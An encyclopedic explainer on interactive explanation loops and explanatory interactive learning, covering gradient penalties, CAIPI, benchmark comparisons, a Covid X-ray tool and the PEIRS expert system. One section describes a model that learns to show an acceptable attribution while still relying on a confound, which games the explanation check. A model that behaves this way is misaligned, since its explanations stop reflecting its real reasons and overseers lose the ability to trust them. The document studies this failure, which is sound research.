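# Interactive explanation loops: how people correct a model's reasons and what the model does with the correction

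## What is an interactive explanation loop?

An interactive explanation loop is a repeated exchange between a person and a machine-learning model. The model makes a prediction and gives a reason for it, the person responds to the reason, and the model changes something before it explains again. The idea draws on explainable AI, which develops ways to show people how a model reached its output, and interactive machine learning, which lets people steer a model's training through an interface. The two fields have mostly worked separately.

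Most explanations are one-shot. A bank's model refuses a loan and lists a low salary as the main factor, the applicant reads this, and the exchange ends. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls such explanations static and reserves "interactive" for a process that takes the person's feedback as input. A static explanation can expose a mistake without giving anyone a way to fix it. Someone who sees that a film service has misjudged their taste can ignore today's recommendation, but tomorrow's will rest on the same misjudgment. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) argues that as long as a recommender's explanation is only the final output, a user's objection to it hardly affects what the model learns later.

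*From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 studies in which people interacted with an AI system knowingly and on purpose. None of the 58 candidates from its search for explainable AI qualified, because they all stopped at explaining. This is partly a result of how papers were categorized, since the 54 include a 2019 paper by Teso and Kersting on correcting a model's explanations, listed under "interactive machine learning". Only about 5 percent of the 54 studies let people actively modify the system. *ReasonX* (2026) still finds that few explanation methods incorporate interactivity.

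### The five steps

Suppose a spam filter has learned from 1,000 junk messages and 1,000 genuine ones, and a batch of the junk carried the sender name "Anna Berg". The filter uses a simple method called naive Bayes. It starts with even odds that a message is junk. For each feature it finds, it multiplies those odds by the feature's frequency in junk mail divided by its frequency in genuine mail. Now a real Anna Berg writes about an invoice and lunch.

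| Feature | Junk messages with it | Genuine messages with it | Effect on the odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender "Anna Berg" | 80 | 10 | × 8 |
| "invoice" | 60 | 30 | × 2 |
| "lunch" | 10 | 40 | × ¼ |

1. The filter predicts. The product of the three factors is 4, so the odds of spam are four to one and the message goes to the junk folder.
2. The filter explains, by displaying the three factors. Such a list is an attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction.
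3. The recipient counter-explains: a sender's name is no reason to call a message junk. A counter-explanation disputes, corrects or adds to the model's reasons, and not only to its answer.
4. The filter updates. Here it simply drops the factor for the name.
5. The filter explains again. The odds are now one to two, the message goes to the inbox, and the new list contains only "invoice" and "lunch". The recipient can see that the correction took effect, and may find something else to object to.

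The sender's name in this example is a confound, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. Confounds are the standard case for this method because a model that uses one can appear to perform very well until the data change.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes the same cycle as an algorithm with four modules, called select, explain, obtain and revise. It repeats until a budget of rounds runs out or the model is good enough. The spam example doesn't show the select step, in which somebody or something chooses the cases a person looks at. A confound that never appears in those cases goes uncorrected. The last step is also easy to neglect. Two of the design principles in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, a survey by Teso and colleagues,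 are that the system should honour people's feedback and show them what effect it had. People may stop giving corrections if these seem to have no effect.

### Three things that resemble the loop

In active learning, the model picks cases, often those it is least certain about, and asks a person for the correct label. The person neither sees nor gives a reason. If Anna Berg's correspondent could only mark her message as genuine, the filter would add one message to its counts and still send an identical message to the junk folder, with odds of about 3.4 to one that it was junk. It would take thirteen such labels for the filter to classify the message as genuine. This illustrates the survey's remark that a few explanations are often worth many labels.

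A bigger difference than speed is what the person can correct. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a label can correct a model only when its answer is wrong. When real junk arrives under Anna Berg's name, the filter gets the answer right, so the label "junk" confirms it and raises the factor for her name. To catch a right answer given for a wrong reason, the person has to see the reason. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) methods train a model on people's corrections to its explanations. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) describes XIL as adding feedback on explanations to the label correction used in active learning.

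A person may also question a model at length without changing it. In *ReasonX*, for example, users add and retract constraints, name the features they care about and get a refined explanation each time, but the classifier stays the same. The 2021 taxonomy distinguishes inspecting an explanation from correcting it. Inspection has its own purpose. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) studies interactive explanations with the stated goal of improving the human's decisions rather than the model's.

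A loan officer can also overrule the model by approving an application it rejected. This changes the outcome for one applicant, but the model will reject the next similar applicant for the same reason, and the officer will have to catch the mistake again.

### What a person can say back

Counter-explanations come in four main kinds, and they ask quite different things of the model.

- "That reason is wrong." In the survey's example, a model takes a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it, and the person marks the snow as irrelevant. Friedrich and colleagues observe that people can usually name a wrong reason more easily than the right one, since most of an image is irrelevant to its label. The catch is that a model barred from using the snow has not thereby learned to look at the dog.
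- "You left something out." Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, separate two cases here. A doctor may point to an irregular heart rhythm, which the model could have derived from the heart trace it already has. Or the doctor may mention the patient's grey pallor, which nobody had recorded, so that the model needs a new input. A radiologist who adds a missing feature to a model's explanation of a Covid diagnosis is making a correction of this general kind.
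- "That concept is misread." A concept is a property with a human name, such as "striped wing", that a model computes on the way to its prediction. The model may find a stripe where there is none, or it may detect the stripe correctly and then give it the wrong weight. Highlighted pixels cannot settle such questions. If a model highlights a red sports car, it remains open whether the prediction depends on there being a car, on its being a sports car or on its being red.
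- "Here is an argument against you." The person accepts the stated facts, perhaps, and disputes what follows from them. Dix and colleagues sketch an exchange in which a system challenges a person's label by showing a nearly identical case with a different label, and the person answers that the two differ because one property is much larger in the first. With a language model the argument can be free text. That is the easiest form to give and probably the hardest to use, since the system must first extract features, concepts or rules from the prose.

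### Where the update lands

The same objection can have very different consequences depending on what it changes. A case-level update affects only the present case or conversation and does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some models that work through concepts allow this directly. A person can switch "striped wing" from present to absent for one bird, and the model recomputes that bird's species but treats the next bird as it did before.

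A lasting update also affects later cases. It may change how the model computes a concept, which alters the result in every later case involving that concept. It may change the weights, either because the person edits them, as in the spam filter, or because the developers retrain the model with the correction included. Or it may change explicit rules. Editing a rule alters many cases at once, and people can foresee the effect better than when they adjust a weight, but two experts may write conflicting rules, and then somebody has to decide between them. The survey describes 2021 work by Daly and colleagues, who stored people's rule edits in a layer on top of an unchanged model. This worked as what the survey calls a "band-aid", but results got worse once the edits departed too far from what the underlying model was doing.

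Dix and colleagues describe the choice as two loops running side by side. In the short-term loop, a person's critique improves the system's immediate responses. In the long-term loop, validated explanations join the training data and shape future behaviour. Validation matters because a mistaken lasting correction spoils every answer it affects, rather than just one. Even a sound lasting correction has drawbacks. The filter that no longer considers the sender's name, for example, will now let through some junk sent under that name. Dix and colleagues leave open who should judge whether a correction holds generally or only in the place where someone made it.

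### Four outcomes that experiments measure

Whether a loop "works" depends on which of four things one has in mind.

Understanding is the person's grasp of how the model behaves. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, propose a demanding criterion. They call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. Experimenters can test the ability to predict by altering a case and asking people what the model will now output.

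Trust is a belief about the model's reliability, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaire ratings. They may also ask separately how accurate people think the model is. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) compares trust and perceived accuracy among people who give no feedback, feedback on the model's decisions, or feedback on its explanations.

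Reliance is a behavior, typically measured as how often people follow the model's advice. This rate means little unless one separates correct advice from incorrect advice, because it also includes the times people followed bad advice.

Performance is how often the answers are correct. If a model may have learned a confound, the test data must be data where the confound no longer helps. In one of Friedrich and colleagues' tests, an uncorrected image classifier scored 99.9 percent on training images containing a square that gave away the answer, and 78.9 percent on test images without that clue. Performance can also mean the accuracy of the decisions that the person and model make together.

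Understanding, trust and accuracy can easily change independently. The recipient who discovers that her filter relies on senders' names understands it better and therefore trusts it less, but the filter is exactly as accurate as it was. Experiments also tend to measure only some of these. Many use a simulated user, a program or stored annotation that supplies the corrections in place of a person, so they can measure the model's performance but not a user's trust or understanding. Others show real people a simulated model, a scripted system that does not learn from them, so they can measure trust but not whether the corrections would have improved a model.

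### From expert systems to learned models

The loop is older than most current machine learning. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, described TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a medical expert correct MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics by applying hand-written rules. In a trace from December 1975, MYCIN names two likely bacteria, and the expert rejects one and says that two others are missing. TEIRESIAS displays the rule behind the rejected conclusion, which had applied only because MYCIN had failed to work out the organism's broader category. It then displays the rules that might have supplied the category and the condition on which each one failed. The expert judges these rules correct, concludes that one is missing and types it in. TEIRESIAS proposes a further condition based on similar rules, adds the finished rule to the knowledge base and reruns the case, and all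 three errors disappear. The trace is a demonstration rather than a test, since Davis created the fault by deleting an existing rule and is listed as the expert, but it includes all five steps of the loop and ends with a lasting update. Learning systems adopted the idea in stages. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) traces the use of people's comments on features back to Croft and Das in 1990. Ware and colleagues introduced the term "interactive machine learning" in 2001 for a system in which a person and a program built a decision tree together. Around 2010, explanatory debugging added explanations to this kind of training.

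By 2018 the models of greatest interest were neural networks with millions of weights, and Weld and Bansal called for explanation systems that people could question and act on. They reasoned that any explanation of such a model leaves things out, so people need to be able to keep exploring until they are satisfied. They listed seven things a person might do after a first explanation, such as asking why the model did not choose another answer, requesting more detail, or changing the input to see what happens. Only the seventh, "adjusting the model", closes the loop, and it was the one they were least sure how to provide. MYCIN showed people the actual rule that had produced its conclusion, so correcting that rule corrected the system. An explanation of a neural network is usually a simplified approximation of it, and editing the approximation does not by itself change the network. Weld and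 Bansal thought a general method for transferring such edits to the network was unlikely, because the simplification generally cannot be reversed, but they expected that methods would be found for particular kinds of model.

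## How does a model learn from being told that a reason is wrong?

Weld and Bansal's problem was that editing an explanation doesn't change the network behind it. Researchers solved this by using the correction in training. One method changes the loss, the number that training is meant to minimize, so that relying on a rejected reason counts as an error. The other turns the correction into extra training examples. Both methods produce lasting updates, and both work on attributions, so the person points at pixels or words. Correcting named concepts requires a model that computes those concepts.

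### A penalty for the wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed a way to correct a model's reasons through its loss function. One of their motivating examples is a model meant to rank pneumonia patients by priority, which had learned to associate asthma with lower risk. This pattern held in the training data because asthma patients had received better care, so more data of the same kind would only have confirmed it.

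The explanation they use is the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes when one input changes slightly. A large gradient on a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would move the prediction. Because the gradient comes from the network's own equations and not from a simplified copy, pushing it towards zero changes the network itself. The person's counter-explanation takes the form of a mask, with a 1 on every input that should not matter in this case and a 0 everywhere else. Training then minimises

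L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + μ Σᵢ θᵢ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, k, j, i | Counters for training examples, classes, inputs (such as pixels) and weights |
| xₙⱼ | The value of input j in example n |
| yₙₖ | 1 if k is the correct class for example n, otherwise 0 |
| pₙₖ | The probability the model gives to class k for example n |
| Aₙⱼ | The mask: 1 if the person marked input j of example n as irrelevant, otherwise 0 |
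| ∂/∂xₙⱼ | The rate at which the expression after it changes as xₙⱼ changes |
| θᵢ | The model's weights |
| λ, μ | The strengths of the penalty on wrong reasons and of the weight decay |

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives high probabilities to the correct answers. The second is the penalty on wrong reasons. The third, weight decay, keeps the weights from growing large. An example without a mask adds nothing to the second term, so people can annotate only some of the examples.

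A hypothetical model judges from a photograph whether a skin lesion is malignant. Its two inputs are the lesion's colour and the presence of a ruler in the picture. The ruler is a confound because doctors tended to measure lesions they already suspected. Colour has a weight of 1 and the ruler has a weight of 2. In one photograph of a malignant lesion, both inputs equal 1, so the score is 3, and the logistic function gives a probability of malignancy of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.953. The prediction is right, but a dermatologist marks the ruler as irrelevant.

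When the ruler's value rises, the logarithm of the "malignant" probability p changes at the rate w(1 − p), where w is the ruler's weight, and the logarithm of the "benign" probability changes at the rate −wp. The gradient is the sum of these rates, w(1 − 2p). Here it is 2 × (1 − 1.905), or about −1.81, so the penalty, λ times its square, is about 3.28λ. If training cuts the ruler's weight to 0.2, p falls to 0.769, the gradient shrinks to about −0.11 and the penalty falls to about 0.012λ.

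Cutting the weight makes the model less sure of a correct answer and raises the cross-entropy from 0.049 to 0.263. Leaving weight decay aside, the smaller weight still gives a lower total loss once λ exceeds about 0.07. Training can also restore the lost confidence without undoing the cut, by raising the weight on colour to 2.8. The probability then returns to 0.953, and the penalty is still only about 0.033λ. Whether this happens depends on how well colour predicts malignancy in the other photographs.

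However, the penalty vanishes at a probability of 0.5, whatever the ruler's weight, because the factor 1 − 2p is zero. Suppose another lesion has a colour value of −2, which points to "benign", and a ruler beside it. With the original weights, the score is zero and the probability is 0.5, but without the ruler the probability would be 0.12. The penalty misses this effect because the ruler raises one class's log-probability exactly as fast as it lowers the other class's, and the two cancel when added. Ross and colleagues summed over the classes because this gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class. As a result, a mask on a case the model is undecided about teaches it very little. The damage is limited in this model because one ruler weight serves all photographs, and the confident cases still push it down.

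The same factor means that a model can reduce its penalty by becoming less confident instead of ignoring the ruler, which is one reason to choose λ carefully. Ross and colleagues found that with a very large λ, the cross-entropy hardly affects training and the model does no better than guessing. If the held-out data contain the same confound, developers also can't use the usual method of picking the λ that gives the best held-out accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the first two terms are about equally large, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

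The main test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 99.6 percent in training and 55 percent on the test, compared with 96 percent for the same network on ordinary digits. With masks over the squares, it did as well as it had on ordinary digits. In another test, Ross and colleagues added measurements of iris flowers to tumour records so that the flowers predicted the diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 92 to 81 percent when the flower data was removed from the test set, and masking that data in training restored almost all of the lost accuracy. No person marked anything in these tests. The masks followed from how the datasets were made, which made the tests easy for a correction method.

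### Copies with the wrong reason scrambled

A loss that uses a model's gradients works only with models that have them. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) puts the correction into the training data instead, so that the method can work with any classifier. The method, CAIPI, gets its explanations from LIME, which alters an input many times, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results.

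1. The model trains on the examples that have labels so far.
2. It selects an unlabelled example, typically one it is unsure about.
3. It predicts a label, and LIME lists the few words or image parts that contributed most.
4. The person checks both. If the label and the reason are right, there is nothing to do. If the label is wrong, the person supplies the correct one, and CAIPI does not ask about the reason. If the label is right and the reason wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted.
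5. For each marked part, CAIPI makes a fixed number of copies of the example. It randomises that part in each copy, or swaps in another value, and keeps everything else, including the label.
6. The example and its copies join the training set, and the next round begins.

In the lesion example, the copies would show the same lesion sometimes with a ruler and sometimes without, always labelled malignant. A model that relies on the ruler does badly on the copies without one, and the simplest way to fit all of them is to give the ruler less weight. Teso and Kersting show that, for linear classifiers, the copies push the classifier to depend less on whatever differs between them. The blind spot at 0.5 does not arise, because each copy is an ordinary training example with its own cross-entropy. However, the method adds many examples (fifteen for three marked parts with five copies each), and somebody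 has to decide what a plausible random value for each part would be.

Teso and Kersting added decoy squares to Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, to compare scrambled copies directly with the gradient penalty. The uncorrected network scored 48.2 percent on the test. Adding one scrambled copy of every training image raised this to 82.1 percent, three copies to 85.1 and five to 85.8, while the gradient penalty reached 85.3. Accuracy on the training images fell from 97.8 percent to 92.4 with five copies, as expected if the model had stopped using the squares. Every image was corrected in advance, so the experiment did not involve an interactive loop.

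The interactive tests used simulated users who never made a mistake. One test used a task from Ross and colleagues in which two rules classify tiny coloured images equally well, so the labels alone cannot determine which rule is intended. A classifier that favours rules with few inputs moved towards whichever rule the corrections supported. A classifier that spreads its weight over many inputs hardly changed, although it could in principle have expressed both rules. An accurate correction may therefore have little effect because of the kind of rule the model tends to learn. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, corrections steadily improved the explanations, but an automatic procedure had decided which words were relevant.

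Teso and Kersting also ran a user study with 17 students from an introductory course on deep learning. The students watched a simulated model learn to classify black-and-white images but did not correct it. There were three sessions of five rounds, one without explanations, one in which the highlighted pixels settled on the correct rule, and one in which they never did. Asked whether the system had learned the correct rule, 6 students said yes without explanations, 11 with the good ones and 2 with the bad ones. Asked whether it had learned to classify images correctly, 11, 13 and 5 said yes. The explanations made the difference, because the predictions were the same in every session, three wrong and then two right. On the question about classifying correctly, bad explanations reduced the number of yeses by six and good ones added only two, but on the question about the rule the two effects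 were about the same size. The study does not show whether trust would grow if people could make corrections themselves.

Those bad explanations are a realistic concern. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, a longer version of the paper, Teso and Kersting (2018) note that early in training a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw a person's attention to irrelevant parts of the example. The model also needs the most correction at this stage.

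### How the methods compare

XIL then spread to other explainers and to scientific data. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to plant research and introduced a version of the penalty that uses GradCAM. This attribution method uses the last layers of an image network to highlight regions of an image, whereas the input gradient scores individual pixels.

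In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues compared six variants on the decoy digits, the decoy clothing and a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches are a natural confound. The table gives test accuracy in percent for four of the methods. Unlike the others, HINT rewards the model for highlighting the right region and does not penalise it for highlighting the wrong one.

| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
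|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Altered copies (as in CAIPI) | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Reward for the right region (HINT) | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| No decoys in the training images | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |

On the two artificial datasets, the gradient penalty and the copies did about as well as if there had been no decoys. None of the methods helped on the real dataset. The gradient penalty also took much less human effort, since it needed only a few dozen masks and the copies needed considerably more. Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the methods could correct a network that had already learned the confound. They let it train normally for 50 passes through the data before switching the corrections on, and four of the six methods worked.

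They also gave the methods meaningless masks to test whether the content of a correction matters. It barely mattered for a method called CDEP, which improved the network's accuracy on the digits by 17.8 percentage points with random masks and 18.2 with correct ones. Published gains from XIL are hard to interpret without this check, because they may not come from the content of the user's corrections.

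### Does forbidding a wrong reason teach the right one?

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) object to using one loss to teach a model both to predict the correct label and to avoid wrong reasons. The cross-entropy term may raise a weight while the penalty for wrong reasons lowers it. If the two effects cancel, the model learns slowly or settles on a poor solution.

Tao and Shokri's test doesn't depend on any attribution method. They trained networks on simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, and cats, which have round ones. The explanation marked a corner of the triangle or part of the circle's edge. They then removed the bodies and tested the networks on the triangles and circles alone, which a network that had learned the intended reason should classify correctly. With 100 training drawings, networks trained on labels alone scored 62.3 percent,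 networks trained with the gradient penalty scored 60.6 percent, and networks trained with Tao and Shokri's own method scored 81.3 percent. With 1,000 drawings, the scores were 84.6, 82.2 and 91.6 percent, in the same order.

The alternative method trains for the two goals in separate steps. One step trains the whole network on the labels. The next gives the network the same image with everything outside the marked region blanked out, and trains only a small extra layer until the features from the full image resemble those from the marked region. This way, the two goals don't require conflicting changes to the same weights.

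This test may understate how well the penalty works, because the drawings had no planted confound and so there was no particular wrong reason for it to remove. Tao and Shokri planted confounds in a further test and report that their method was again the most accurate, but they concede that it cannot force a model to use only the right reasons.

The coloured-images puzzle in Ross and colleagues supports the objection and suggests what to do about it. One of the two valid rules concerns the corner pixels. A mask over everything except the corners brought the network to 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, where labels alone took almost 10,000. A mask over only the corners, which rules out that one reason and leaves the network to find the other, made accuracy worse until there was enough data. The benefit therefore depends on how much the mask excludes. Masking everything but the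 right reason in effect identifies the right reason, whereas masking one confound leaves the model to find the right reason from the data, and it might find another confound instead.

Telling a model the right reason is also not enough by itself. HINT does this, but on the clothing images it left the network as badly misled as before, presumably because a network can use the shirt and the decoy square at the same time. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining feedback on right and wrong reasons, which seems right but takes more work from the person.

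### Does only the explanation change?

A more worrying possibility is that the model learns to produce an acceptable attribution but keeps using the confound. Such a case is easy to construct for the gradient penalty. For example, a lesion model's output might jump from 0.2 to 0.95 when the ruler's value passes 0.5 and stay flat on either side. At a ruler value of 1 the gradient is zero, so the explanation shows no reliance on the ruler and there is no penalty, yet removing the ruler flips the answer. CAIPI would catch this model because it removes the ruler from its copies of the image.

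There are signs that something similar happens in real networks. Friedrich and colleagues used three attribution methods to score, from 0 to 100, how strongly the explanations highlighted the confound. On the digits, the gradient penalty lowered the score from 23.1 to 0.0 when measured with the gradient itself, from 38.7 to 13.3 with GradCAM, and from 59.8 to 32.1 with LIME. All three scores improved, but only the gradient score, which the training had optimised, fell to zero.

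On digit images where the decoy is random, the corrected network reaches 98.8 percent test accuracy, as high as a network that never saw a decoy, so it can't be relying on the decoy much. Some of the remaining highlighting is then probably due to errors in LIME and GradCAM, which sometimes contradicted each other. There is no such evidence for the skin lesions. With the GradCAM penalty, the GradCAM score for the coloured patches fell from 35.2 to 0.9 while accuracy stayed at 88.4 percent. Friedrich and colleagues count this as a success for XIL because the explanations improved, but the results would look the same if little except the explanations had changed.

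The same problem affects the most detailed recent study. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* tests CAIPI, the penalty and a hybrid of the two on 1,830 photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female. Gender classifiers tend to pick up on surroundings and stereotyped objects. The study simulated a user's corrections with outlines of each person from the dataset, treating everything outside the outline as irrelevant. It corrected five images per round.

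| Training | Accuracy (%) | Share of attribution on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 74.6 | 0.74 |
| CAIPI, one copy, uncertain images | 75.4 | 0.70 |
| CAIPI, five copies, confident images | 66.1 | 0.58 |
| Penalty with GradCAM, confident images | 71.1 | 0.67 |
| Hybrid with GradCAM, one copy, confident images | 73.3 | 0.51 |

The hybrid shifts much of the attribution onto the person but loses about one point of accuracy. CAIPI's small gain in the second row amounts to about two of the 257 test images. The background column is uncertain evidence, because GradCAM produced the measurements and also guided the training in the last two rows. The accuracy column is ambiguous too, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a stereotyped background would help a classifier on both. A model that stopped using the background might therefore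 score lower even though its reasons had improved. A test set with swapped backgrounds would have shown whether the models still relied on the background.

The study also reports fairer errors, but with CAIPI and five copies, the errors became more balanced because the classifier got worse for both women and men, and slightly more so for men. Women made up 53.8 percent of the misclassified people before correction and 52.0 percent after. Multiplying these shares by the error rates shows that misclassified women rose from about 13.7 to 17.6 percent of all test images, and misclassified men from 11.7 to 16.3 percent.

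### Somebody has to notice the confound

All of this assumes that a person has noticed that a reason is wrong. That person could instead delete the rulers from the photographs, which Tao and Shokri consider simpler and more effective for known confounds. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to deletion because people's masks can be imprecise, and the model can still use a penalised input if necessary. Their masks can also differ from case to case, which suits a feature that is relevant in some examples and irrelevant in others.

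If nobody knows about a confound, the explanation has to reveal it, and it may not. In one of the digit images that Friedrich and colleagues show, GradCAM doesn't highlight the decoy, although the uncorrected network plainly depended on it. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, point out that explanations can also make a classifier look better than it is. If the model picks the cases and explains them one at a time, its flaws may lie in cases it doesn't pick. Their remedy is a global explanation, which summarizes how the classifier behaves across regions of the data. The person uses it to choose examples that they expect the classifier to get wrong. In simulations, this did as well as or better than letting either the machine or an unaided person choose.

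Ross and colleagues describe a method for finding alternative models when nobody knows in advance which reasons are wrong. One trains a network, masks the inputs that had the largest gradients, trains a second network that can't rely on them, and repeats the process. An expert then compares several models that are accurate for different reasons. On the decoy digits, the second network already reached normal test accuracy, although nobody had pointed out the squares. Choosing the right model still takes judgment, because the confounded model has the advantage when accuracy is measured on confounded data.

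Correcting one confound sometimes exposes another, as the loop is meant to do. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches in the skin photographs, the attributions showed the network attending to the dark corners of the images, a confound they had not known about. This may help explain why removing the patches had not improved accuracy.

The choice of predictions to inspect also matters. Active learning normally presents the uncertain ones, and CAIPI does the same. In the gender study, images on which the model was correct and more than 90 percent confident were usually the better choice, which makes sense if the aim is to find right answers with wrong reasons. The penalty may also contribute, since the study prints the same loss as Ross and colleagues, and in a two-class problem that penalty is close to zero when the model is undecided.

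Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand (2026), in *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance*, criticise the standard set-up on related grounds. In most work on images, experts mark the relevant evidence before training begins, without knowing what the model will look at. Much of that effort may go into preventing mistakes the model would never have made. In their version, the expert watches the explanations during training and places a few points where the model is attending to something irrelevant, and the method estimates the full evidence from these points. With a simulated expert, it matched or exceeded the performance and explanation quality of methods that had the complete annotations, and needed fewer interactions.

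## What happens when a clinician adds a feature the model left out?

The corrections in the last section mostly told a model what to ignore. Clinicians often have the opposite complaint, that the model has overlooked something. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) gives an example from a tool for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The tool labelled one image "not Covid". Its explanation listed an enlarged heart as probable, and air-space opacification, emphysema, a collapsed lung and fibrosis as improbable. Air-space opacification is a pale area on the X-ray where something other than air, often fluid, fills part of the lung. A senior radiologist replied that the explanation did not mention an air-space opacification in the right upper lobe, which was consistent with Covid.

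Air-space opacification was already the first item on the tool's list, so the person was not giving the model a new feature. The tool had a detector for opacification, but the detector had given it a low score. Telling the tool that opacification matters would not have helped, because the fault was in the detector.

### Why the tool missed the opacification

*Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays* (Khincha, Krishnan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool works. One neural network estimates the probability of conditions such as pneumonia. Another checks for two kinds of shadow, air-space opacification and a fainter haze called ground-glass opacity. A decision tree then applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to these estimates to reach a diagnosis, and the tests that led to the diagnosis serve as its explanation.

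In the tree that Khincha and colleagues published, an opacification probability above 0.5 is enough for a diagnosis of Covid. (The 2022 example lists findings that this tree doesn't use, so it probably comes from another version.) Yet the shadow detector was right only 88 percent of the time, with five possible answers (either shadow alone, both, neither or unknown).

The network's training data were also odd, because a radiologist had marked shadows only on the Covid images. The developers assumed that healthy lungs had none, and recorded "unknown" for patients with pneumonia or tuberculosis. Every labelled example of air-space opacification therefore came from a Covid patient, although pneumonia can cause it too. The network may have learned the general look of a Covid X-ray rather than the opacification itself.

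The tool as a whole classified 97.3 percent of 328 test images correctly, compared with 98.5 percent for a single network without named features. The tool's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only 30 of the images came from Covid patients and the tool missed 7 of them.

### Thirteen rejected explanations

The radiologist assessed the tool's explanations for 30 images. The table's columns give his opinion of each diagnosis, not the patient's confirmed condition.

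| Explanation | Diagnosis correct | Diagnosis wrong | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

He rejected 13 explanations, including all those for diagnoses he thought wrong or could not judge. In four cases he agreed with the diagnosis and rejected only the reason, an objection that a label could not have recorded.

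Srinivasan and colleagues find the rejections partly encouraging because they propose that if a person refutes an explanation, it was intelligible to that person. (This idea later developed into a protocol for exchanges between people and language models.) The test applies only to rejections, so it doesn't show whether the 17 explanations he accepted were intelligible to him.

Explanations in clinical terms seem easier to engage with than highlighted pixels. In the 2020 study, a radiologist compared each kind of explanation with a plain alternative that did not depend on the diagnosis. In the 18 cases where the text was relevant, the radiologist preferred it to a table of the same probabilities 13 times and never preferred the table. In the 21 cases where the visual explanation was relevant, the radiologist preferred GradCAM's highlighting 5 times and a simple outline of the lungs 8 times.

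A second radiologist repeated the 2022 assessment and rejected different explanations than the first. Srinivasan and colleagues don't give the numbers, so it is hard to know how much the two disagreed. Their disagreement matters for any lasting update to the model, because a correction that satisfies one radiologist may introduce what another considers an error.

### Three meanings of "you left something out"

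Dix and colleagues distinguished between features that a model could derive from its existing input and information that nobody had recorded. The X-ray case adds a third category, a feature that the model already checks for but gets wrong.

| What went wrong | Example | Lasting update needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a feature it knows | An opacification with a low score | Retrain the detector with the region marked |
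| The input shows the feature, but the model has no name for it | The surface texture of a polyp in an endoscopy image | Add a concept, and a rule that uses it |
| The input does not contain the information | The patient's history, when the X-ray suggests tuberculosis | Add a data field and collect values for it |

Srinivasan and colleagues note that to train the model on a misread feature, the radiologist would have to mark the part of the image that contains the opacification, in addition to giving his sentence. It is quicker to set "air-space opacification" to present and run the tree again. With the published tree, this would change the answer to Covid, but only for this patient.

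An unnamed feature takes more work to add. Someone has to supply a formula for it or enough labelled examples to train a new detector, and then the part of the model that makes the diagnosis has to use the result.

If the input lacks the information a model needs, better training on the same images may not help at all. Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate this with a scatter of points in two classes that look randomly mixed. A geographer then supplies a map showing that all the points in one class are port cities. A classifier given the coastlines can go from guessing to perfect accuracy.

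When a clinician adds a finding that an explanation left out, it isn't always clear what is wrong with the tool. An explanation taken from a decision tree lists only the tests on the path to the answer, so the tool may have no detector for the missing finding, or it may have detected the finding correctly and never used it. In the second case, the tool needs a new rule and the detector can stay as it is.

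A tool built once can't do any of this, because its networks, tree and input format are fixed and the radiologist's reply doesn't change them. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that people lose patience fastest with a machine that repeats the same kind of mistake on the same kind of data, and they expect the Covid tool to do this.

### PEIRS, where an objection became a rule

They contrast it with PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, which Srinivasan had programmed as a postdoctoral researcher. PEIRS wrote comments on blood tests and other laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A pathologist checked the comments, and objecting to one led directly to a new rule.

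The method, called ripple-down rules, developed from years of maintaining an earlier medical expert system. According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, experts asked about a judgment justified it but never described how they had reached it, and the justification varied with the context. With ripple-down rules, an expert therefore only has to justify a judgment in one context, and the system applies that justification only in that context.

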